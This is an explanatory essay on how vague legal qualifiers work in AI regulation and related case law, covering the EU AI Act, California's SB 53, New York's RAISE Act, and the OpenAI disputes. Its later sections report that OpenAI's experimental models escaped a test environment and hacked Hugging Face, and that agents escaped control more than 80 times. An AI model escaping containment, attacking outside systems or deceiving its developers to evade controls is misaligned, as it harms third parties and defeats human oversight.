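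In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice explained how to judge such cases (C-340/21). Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency, and in July 2019 the media reported that personal data on more than six million people had appeared online. Hundreds of them sued. One, identified as VB, sought about €510 in compensation for her fear that someone might misuse her data. The first Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

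The EU court held that the breach alone did not prove the measures inappropriate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage the risk of a breach, not to eliminate it. But the court also held that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate, because the GDPR's accountability principle requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. VB could not have inspected the agency's servers, so leaving the burden of proof on her would have made the duty nearly impossible to enforce.

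The agency can't meet this burden just by showing that it considered the risks and chose some measures. National courts must examine the substance of the measures and how the organisation applied them, and decide whether they suited the risks. An expert's report may help, but it isn't always necessary or sufficient. The court's approach goes further than the audits under the Joint Commitment of September 2026, which check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended".

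The agency also argued that criminals had caused the damage. The court replied that this did not automatically excuse the agency, which would have to prove that it was in no way responsible. The court accepted that fear of misuse can count as damage, but VB still had to show that she had actually suffered it.

An AI developer that owed a similar duty would be in much the same position if its model weights were stolen. The theft would not prove that the developer had broken a promise of "appropriate" security. But a judge would examine its security arrangements, and the developer would struggle to defend them if it had kept no record of why it chose them.

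### When "reasonable" was too vague to enforce

An American court reached a very different result about data security in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Against company policy, someone had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a billing manager's computer, which exposed a document with personal information on about 9,300 patients. A security firm found the document in 2008 and offered LabMD its services. When LabMD declined, the firm gave the document to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

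The FTC decided in 2016 that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice and ordered the laboratory to maintain a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed to protect" personal information. LabMD challenged the order and won.

The appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that careless security could be an unfair practice, but it objected to the order, which required LabMD to overhaul its whole security programme but contained "precious little" about how. The court imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of disobeying the order. An FTC expert would testify that a reasonable programme needed a particular safeguard, and LabMD's expert would testify that it didn't. Because the order didn't mention that safeguard, a judge could not say that LabMD had clearly violated the order. A judge who sided with the FTC anyway would in effect be adding a requirement and punishing LabMD for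 not having met it already. Repeating this for each safeguard would put the judge in charge of running the company's security.

American courts can still enforce a duty of reasonable security. In 2015 another appeals court let the FTC sue the Wyndham hotel group over its security after hackers had broken in three times. It held that Wyndham had fair notice that security as poor as the FTC alleged could be unlawful. The FTC was asking a court to decide whether Wyndham's past conduct had been bad enough, which judges do in every negligence case. LabMD, by contrast, faced an order. Someone who disobeys an order can be punished for that alone, so judges insist that it spell out what the person must do.

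Whether a vague word works therefore depends partly on when someone applies it. A judge can use "reasonable" to assess what a company did, after hearing evidence from both sides. But an order to act reasonably in future works badly if nobody specifies what it requires before punishing a breach. The same problem would arise if a regulator found an AI developer's safeguards weak and ordered it to adopt "robust" ones.

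The FTC responded by writing more specific orders. From 2019, its data security settlements typically listed safeguards such as yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and systems to detect intrusions. The FTC also set stricter requirements for the outside assessors who check each company's security programme, and required senior managers to certify compliance every year. The orders kept the general duty to maintain a suitable programme but added specific requirements that a judge could check, so losing a case over vague wording seems to have led to better supervision.

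### How ambitious is "highest possible"?

Vague promises are usually weakest in treaties, because states rarely agree to let anyone judge their compliance. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, for example, each state writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution. The treaty says that each new plan "will" go further than the last and "reflect its highest possible ambition". But the same sentence also refers to states' differing responsibilities, capabilities and national circumstances, so a government with a modest plan can always say that its circumstances allowed no more. A committee oversees compliance, but the treaty forbids it to act in an adversarial or punitive way.

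In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states have only limited discretion over the content of their climate plans under the Paris Agreement. Many lawyers had read the treaty as leaving the level of ambition to each state. The court said a state must use due diligence in preparing its plan, and that the plan must be capable of contributing adequately to the treaty's temperature goal, which the court took to be limiting warming to 1.5°C. It considered the standard of due diligence stringent because climate change is such a serious threat.

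The court treated preparing a plan, communicating it and keeping it up to date as duties of result, so a state that submits nothing has failed to meet them. It treated carrying out the plan as a duty of conduct. A state that misses its target has not necessarily broken the treaty, but it must have taken measures that could reasonably be expected to achieve the target.

The court said that the standard of "highest possible ambition" varies with a state's past emissions, level of development and national circumstances. Germany must therefore do more than Malawi, but the opinion contains no formula for how much more. A court hearing a real dispute would have to decide what share of the world's remaining effort was "adequate" for one country, and experts disagree widely about that.

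Under the Seoul pledge, each AI company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk, just as each state sets its own climate target. The court's reasoning suggests that those who set their own targets may not be free to choose trivial ones, provided the targets serve a goal that everyone has accepted. The court could find such a goal in the Paris Agreement because the treaty specifies a limit on warming. The Seoul pledge has no equivalent number, so a judge deciding whether a company's threshold was too lax would have much less to compare it with.

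The opinion is not binding, and a state can bring a case against another only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction in some form. A state can also end its duty to submit plans by leaving the treaty, as the United States did in January 2026. But the court held that customary international law separately requires every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. The opinion may have more practical effect in national courts, which can cite it when citizens sue their own governments.

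## How do AI laws use these words, and who decides what they mean?

The EU's AI Act qualifies its duties with many of the same words as company pledges, but regulators can fine a company that interprets them too loosely. The Act rarely defines these words. For high-risk AI systems, most of the detail should come from technical standards that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one of these "harmonised" standards is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. For other duties, the detail comes from Commission guidelines and from codes of practice that companies help to write. Courts can overrule any of these interpretations.

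| Duty | Qualifier in the text | Who supplies the detail | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks of high-risk systems (Article 9) | "in as far as technically feasible" | Standards organisations | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Use good data in high-risk systems (Article 10) | "to the best extent possible" | Standards organisations | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | No guaranteed level of literacy | The Commission and a board of national representatives | February 2025, amended July 2026 |
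| Mark AI-generated content (Article 50) | "as far as this is technically feasible" | Commission guidelines and a code of practice | August 2026 |
| Control the risks of the most capable models (Article 55) | "state of the art", "adequate" | A code of practice, until a standard exists | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |

### High-risk systems

High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants and AI that performs safety functions in products such as lifts. Article 9 requires their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments kept this wording. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the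 sentence does not specify who decides this.

In practice, the provider is the first to judge whether its system complies. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, it can make this assessment before sale without an outside inspector. But its technical documentation must show that the system complies, so an authority that doubts the provider's judgement can examine the reasoning behind it.

Suppose tests show that a hiring tool marks down people who took time off to care for children. Engineers can stop the tool from using employment dates, so removing that cause of bias is technically feasible, even if they can't remove every indirect sign of a career break. The provider would struggle to argue that retraining the tool cost too much, because Article 9, unlike Article 50, does not list cost as a consideration. The provider's best argument might be that another paragraph of Article 9 limits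 the duty to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate.

Article 9 is firmer about testing. Providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. The thresholds need only be "appropriate", but providers can't choose them after seeing the results.

#### When is data good enough?

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's 2021 proposal lacked this qualifier. Critics pointed out that no large dataset is free of errors, so an unqualified duty would have put almost every provider in breach and left regulators to choose whom to punish.

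The qualifier solves that problem but does not specify when a provider can stop checking for errors. Suppose a company trains a diagnostic system on 100,000 scans, of which 2,000 have the wrong label. A doctor charges €5 to recheck each scan, and each round of checks finds half of the remaining errors. The first round costs €500,000 and corrects 1,000 labels, or €500 per correction. The second costs €1,000 per correction and the third €2,000. Every round is possible, so a literal reader would require all of them. A more sensible reader would rely on the phrase "in view of the intended purpose" and let the provider stop once the remaining errors no longer affect patients. A standard could define that point by setting an acceptable error rate or a method for calculating one.

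Article 15 has the same difficulty, since it requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Its accuracy requirement is more useful because, although the level need only be "appropriate", the provider must declare it in the instructions. A hospital that buys a system with a declared accuracy of 94% can then test that figure on its own patients' scans.

Software can't settle these questions either. Lawniczak studied how computers might check compliance with the Act and suggests representing the Act's vague phrases in fuzzy logic, which gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If a program scored a dataset's completeness at 0.7, someone would still have to decide whether 0.7 was enough.

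#### Waiting for the standards

The standards organisations fell behind schedule, and the EU postponed the duties that depended on their standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble cites as reasons the late standards and guidance, delays in setting up national authorities, and the risk that keeping the original timetable could have significantly raised compliance costs.

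Under Kaplow's analysis, open standards would suit a field as new as AI, because they spare legislators from working out every detail in advance. But this saved less work than it seemed to, because companies still needed the detail before they could comply at a reasonable cost. Open wording therefore contributed to a delay of sixteen months for some systems and a year for others. A precise rule written in 2024 could have applied on time, though it might have been a bad one.

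### A literacy duty that lost its hedge

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly. The 2024 text required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of it. The version the European Union adopted in 2026 requires only measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and explicitly does not require companies to guarantee a specific level for any individual.

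The new version drops the words "to their best extent", but the duty it imposes is weaker. The old version was an efforts clause with a goal, so a regulator could ask whether employees knew enough and, if they didn't, whether the company could have done more. Under the new version, a company can comply even if its employees learn very little.

A bank might let 500 employees use an AI tool to assess loan applications and send them a two-page guide. Under the old text, the bank would have had to argue that the guide was the best it could do to give them sufficient knowledge. It can now argue that the guide supported their AI literacy. A regulator could reply that the measures must still take into account the employees' training and the people affected by the system, and that two pages are too few for decisions about loans.

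Legislators made the change mainly to reduce the burden on companies, particularly small ones. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. These examples and objectives could restore some of the lost precision, but they won't bind companies as the old text did.

### Marking AI-generated content

The marking duty shows what "feasible" can mean once a regulator has interpreted it. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-made. The Act requires their methods to be reliable, effective, robust and interoperable (able to work with other providers' tools) "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers can take account of the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The duty began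 on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

In guidelines published that July, the European Commission (2026) called technical feasibility "an objective notion" that does not depend on a provider's own resources. A small start-up can't call a watermark infeasible if the technology is available and works for its type of content. But no provider has to use a technique that is still in development. "State of the art" means accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research, and providers must update their methods as practice improves.

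Cost matters only in limited cases. The Commission says the cost of some solutions may be disproportionate when they would do little to help people recognise AI-made content. For example, a car's navigation system may use a less robust kind of marking if its output cannot leave the vehicle. Engineering designs may need no marking if only a fixed group of professionals inside the companies concerned will see them. Both are allowed because marking would achieve little, so a provider of a popular image generator could not claim the same treatment just because watermarking was expensive.

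#### What the code adds

A code of practice makes the duty much more specific. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the code with the guidelines, lists digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark as mandatory under the code, while the guidelines leave the choice of technique open. A signatory that omits the watermark therefore can't easily defend itself by arguing about what "robust" means.

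Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't will need to justify their own measures to the authorities, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. The law firm adds that the Commission has not identified any single technique that currently meets the Act's standards. So a company that used only a watermark would have a weak case, even though the guidelines allow a single technique if it meets all four requirements. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

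The AI Office, part of the Commission, judges most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and most of those built into very large online platforms. National authorities judge most of the others. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines and act on outside complaints. If a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. During an investigation, it can make a company's commitments binding, which would give a promise such as "we will improve our watermark" a legal force that it lacks in a voluntary pledge.

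The Commission has considerable power because it both interprets the words and enforces them against the largest providers. But its guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, so a company that thinks the Commission has read "feasible" too strictly can challenge a fine in court.

### A ban that depends on "reasonable" safeguards

The 2026 amendments also prohibit AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. When a system is not intended to produce such material but foreseeably could, selling it is unlawful only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" that outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse.

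Under the amending regulation's preamble, safeguards should be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. "Sufficiently reduce" is more lenient than the article's "reliably prevent". If a filter blocked 99 of every 100 attempts, the provider could cite the preamble and a regulator could cite the article. The regulator would probably have the better argument, especially if users could easily repeat the attempt that worked, because the article is the binding text.

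Without the qualifier, the ban might cover almost any capable image generator, because a determined user can sometimes get round even good safeguards. The preamble's argument that the ban is a proportionate restriction on freedom of expression rests partly on the limit to "reasonable and adequate" measures, and a ban without that limit would have been easier to challenge in court.

### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

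The Act imposes further duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model may qualify if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. Until a harmonised standard exists, they may use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't follow the code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. When the code appeared in July 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

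Signing the code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard would. The amending regulation describes the code's legal effect as limited, because following it does not create a presumption that the company has complied with the Act. The Commission could therefore, in principle, find that a company had breached the Act even if it had followed every measure in the code.

The safety chapter defines several of its own qualifiers. A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so convenience is not a reason for choosing it. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond existing best practice. The marking guidelines define the phrase less strictly, so accepted good practice is enough. The difference is defensible because a poor test of whether a model helps with biological weapons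 could do far more damage than a poor watermark, but a company can't assume that the phrase means the same thing throughout EU law on AI.

The chapter also limits when signatories can skip outside tests. They must have independent evaluators test a model unless they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and still found no qualified ones. A company that first contacted a testing firm two days before launch could not use this exception.

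#### Comparison with a safe model

Signatories may also skip outside testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model should normally have passed the code's full risk assessment, and the company must know enough about its design and safeguards to make the comparison. The new model must do no better than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk.

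This comparison works differently from the competitor clauses in company frameworks. A developer can't justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a careless rival, because a carelessly released model would not normally qualify as a safe reference. The full-assessment requirement should also prevent a company from releasing a long series of models, each slightly riskier than the last, without a fresh assessment.

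Companies define acceptable risk for themselves, as they do under the Seoul pledge. But they must send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. The Office can dispute their definitions, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act against companies.

### Japan's duties to endeavour

Japanese statutes often impose a duty to endeavour (*doryoku gimu*), which requires someone to try to do something and usually carries no penalty. Courts rarely award damages for breach of such a duty alone. Officials can still cite it when they press a company to change its conduct, and many Japanese companies take this pressure seriously.

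Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 applies this kind of duty more to the use of AI than to its safety. Businesses must endeavour to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI. They must also cooperate with government measures. That duty isn't softened by the word "endeavour", but it carries no penalty. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give businesses guidance and advice. A company that ignored the advice would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with officials.

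A soft duty can later become a firm one. Under Japan's equal employment law of 1985, employers had to endeavour to treat women equally with men in recruitment, hiring, job assignment and promotion. A 1997 revision replaced these duties with prohibitions on discrimination, which took effect in April 1999.

The change affected at least one important case, brought by female employees of Nomura Securities, which had long put men and women on separate career tracks. In 2002 the Tokyo District Court held that the practice had become unlawful only in April 1999, when the prohibitions took effect. The company's conduct had not changed, so the case is unusually direct evidence that firmer wording can matter when someone has the right to sue and a court can decide.

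Supporters of Japan's AI law could argue that it may develop in the same way, once companies are used to the idea and officials know more about the harms. But the first revision of this kind took twelve years. A soft duty may be a sensible start where legislators can safely learn slowly, though that is doubtful for AI.

### "Reasonable care" in California and New York

American legislators have mostly borrowed their wording from negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose such risks. Legislators changed the phrase in August 2024,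 after Anthropic and others asked for amendments.

Under the bill, courts interpreting the phrase could consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models. Since the comparison was only one factor, a developer could not have escaped liability just by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

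Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether "reasonable care" would have worked.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. Like California's SB 53, the amended law relies largely on developers' own published frameworks. It also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

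New York thus kept a precise duty to report but dropped a vague duty not to release dangerous models. It is easier for officials to check whether a report arrived within 72 hours than whether a risk was unreasonable. But a developer can meet the reporting deadline after releasing a model it should have held back, and under the amended law courts can no longer apply the original prohibition to that decision.

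### Are such words too vague to obey?

Opponents of a "reasonable care" duty argue that an AI developer can't know what the duty requires until a court has ruled. A surgeon accused of carelessness can point to textbooks and other surgeons' practice, but a developer deciding how long to test a new model has few precedents. A jury might assess that decision after a disaster, when the danger looks obvious. Cautious developers might then withhold useful models, and small developers might leave the market because they can't afford the legal advice.

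American constitutional law partly supports this objection. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, because the law set no ascertainable standard of guilt. But in *Nash v. United States* (1913), the court had earlier rejected a similar challenge to the criminal provisions of the Sherman Act. Justice Holmes wrote that people's fate often depends on correctly estimating how a jury will later judge a matter of degree. Courts also tend to tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil, as it would have been under SB 1047.

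The usual reply is that people have long lived with a vague duty of care. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his best judgement, but the court held that this was not enough and asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. Under the same standard, a developer could lose even if it sincerely believed its tests were adequate.

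Negligence law can also require more than an industry normally does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A court might likewise find an AI developer negligent even if its safeguards matched those of its rivals.

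This history is a good answer to the claim that nobody can comply with a vague duty, but a weaker one to the complaint about uncertainty. The tug owner learned only after losing the barges that he needed radios. Judges have also worked out what prudence requires from many storms and fires, while everyone hopes that AI catastrophes will be too rare for judges to learn much from them. The EU's approach to marking reduces the uncertainty by giving companies detailed guidance before anyone imposes a fine, though the delay to the high-risk duties shows that such guidance may arrive late.

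Developers would still have a duty of reasonable care if legislators removed the phrase "reasonable care" from an AI bill, because people harmed by a model may still be able to sue for negligence. Those lawsuits normally can't begin until someone has been harmed, but SB 1047 would also have let California's attorney general act against a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

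## Can a company be held to its own published wording?

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires each large developer to write its own safety framework and lets the state penalise the developer for departing from it. The law contains no general duty of reasonable care. No judge appears to have interpreted a framework under this law yet, so nobody knows how much a vague clause would require. People who want to enforce public promises outside these frameworks have to use older laws against deceiving customers, misleading investors and causing harm through carelessness.

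### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a developer is large if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The requirement to "comply with" the framework makes a previously voluntary policy legally binding.

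The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. A developer could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessment by writing that it uses outside assessors when it considers them helpful.

Whenever a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the state investigates.

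A separate provision forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether a large developer is following its framework. The law exempts a statement only if it was both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless statement can still break the law.

The exception covers only statements. Suppose a company promises in its framework to have every model tested by outsiders, a manager wrongly reports that a test took place, and the company announces that it followed its framework. If the company had good reason to trust the manager, the exception would protect the announcement but would not excuse the missing test.

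Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments cut this maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The law doesn't define how to count violations, so a company that released one untested model to a million people might have committed one violation or many.

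### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the law began within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards for models in that category, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

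OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had tried to clarify that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability.

| Model | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
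|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk, with long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High cyber risk, without long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | No safeguards required |
| High cyber risk, autonomy uncertain | Safeguards required | Depends on OpenAI's assessment |

The bottom row may describe GPT-5.3-Codex best. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies and on the judgement of its own experts, including an internal safety group. The Midas Project argued that this evidence could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A high benchmark score doesn't necessarily show long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, but the company should explain why this one doesn't.

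Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, didn't think the documents were ambiguous. He accused OpenAI of blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. This is probably the better objection, because it holds whichever reading of the documents is right.

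The timing also creates a legal difficulty for OpenAI. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the sentence in the safety report changed what the framework required, OpenAI arguably had to publish both. Otherwise, OpenAI would need to show that the framework had always had that meaning.

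A judge could read an unclear clause against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, though this applies to the statute, not to a company's framework. But judges are often reluctant to penalise someone who followed a plausible reading of an unclear text. The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, but it would not help if the company had departed from its framework.

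The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has apparently announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. The office's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI centred on a different incident.

OpenAI's official framework under California's law has also changed, and is now the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. If a safeguard appears only in the older Preparedness Framework, skipping it may no longer breach the duty to comply. OpenAI would still be barred from making misleading statements, in any document it publishes, about how it manages catastrophic risk.

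### Does the law reward loose wording?

If only a developer's own words bind it, every firm promise it makes is another way it can break the law. Suppose a company promises 30 days of outside testing before each of its 12 yearly releases and expects to fall short on one release in ten. If the state caught every failure and treated each as one violation, the company would face average penalties of up to 0.1 × 12 × $1 million = $1.2 million a year. It could avoid most of those penalties by promising "appropriate" testing instead.

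This saving is less than a quarter of 1% of revenue for any company large enough for the duty to apply. A company would therefore loosen its wording mainly to avoid an investigation, bad press and having its internal messages shown in court, rather than to save on fines. But small fines also give a company little reason to keep its word. If finishing a test would cause a delay costing $5 million, a company that cared only about money would release the model and pay the $1 million fine, even if it was certain to be caught. Under the original $10 million maximum, it would have finished the test if it thought the chance of paying the full penalty was above 50%.

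Several parts of SB 53 discourage loose wording, but only weakly. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", so a statement of good intentions would probably not qualify. A developer that weakens its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, but no official can reject them. The 30 days appear to run from the change itself, so on a literal reading, a company could loosen a clause, release a model under the new version and publish its reasons four weeks later.

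Employees may be a better check. A developer cannot punish staff who handle critical safety risks for telling the attorney general about a violation they have reasonable cause to suspect. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Legislators did not shift the burden of proof in this way for breaches of the framework itself, which the state presumably has to prove. Loose wording weakens this check too, because an employee can more confidently report that the developer missed a 30-day test than that a test was inappropriate.

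Companies have not all retreated since. xAI removed its figures for deaths and damage, but Meta added numerical thresholds in 2026. A company may also want to impress the rivals, customers and European regulators who read these documents. A duty written by someone other than the company would be the more reliable remedy.

#### The changes OpenAI asked for

OpenAI requested such a duty in August 2026. A month earlier, its experimental models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the attack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules. It fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk,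 meaning a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Late amendments had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Developers would have to monitor their models for conduct that could both bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise confidential information. This definition is fairly narrow, since an agent that broke into a server only to use its computing power might not meet it. Even so, a company could not avoid the monitoring duty by rewriting its framework.

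Critics suspected OpenAI of self-interest. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar argument against state regulation a year earlier, warning Newsom that start-ups often cannot absorb compliance costs.

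It was unclear whether California's legislators could act in the few days left in their session. OpenAI could have written the same monitoring duty into its official framework without waiting for them, and SB 53 would have made it enforceable against OpenAI at once. That commitment would not have bound its rivals, which may be why OpenAI preferred a change in the law. The Next Web noted that the company had not said whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed.

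### Promises that deceive customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a company's broken promise without an AI statute. It can pursue a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it does not have to prove intent. In 2002 it settled with the drug maker Eli Lilly, which had promised to protect customers' privacy and then exposed the email addresses of 669 people subscribed to a Prozac reminder service. In 2020 it settled with Zoom, which had advertised end-to-end encryption for its video calls but used a weaker kind.

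Zoom's claim was precise enough for an engineer to check, but the FTC has also pursued hedged promises. The Wyndham hotel group said in its privacy policy that it made "commercially reasonable efforts" to maintain firewalls and other safeguards. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had failed to use firewalls at critical points and had let hotels store payment card details in readable text. In 2014 a federal judge refused to dismiss the deception claim. Wyndham settled the following year, so no court decided whether its efforts had been reasonable.

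A public statement can therefore still be challenged even if it contains an efforts clause. A company that says it uses reasonable efforts to secure its models implies that it is making some, so if it does almost nothing, the statement is false when published. "We may test our models" is much harder to challenge because it implies very little about what the company does.

The FTC's power to enforce safety frameworks is limited. Few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's threshold for biological weapons, so the agency might struggle to show that a broken promise about that threshold affected consumers' decisions. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under its main statute. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for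 violating it.

#### California's case against OpenAI

State officials can often move faster. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Its title page does not cite SB 53, although that law lets the state base a claim on violations of other statutes.

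Much of the case concerns OpenAI's public assurances. Bonta alleges that the company said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In his account, it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and learned of an attack lasting about two and a half days only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If he can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to defend its assurances by arguing about what "robust" monitoring means. A spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

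Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law could exceed those under SB 53. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. At that amount, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, counted this way, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants.

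Even a state still has difficulty getting evidence. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The lawsuit should eventually give his office more access.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims under the state's deceptive-practices law and for negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. None of these claims requires a law about AI.

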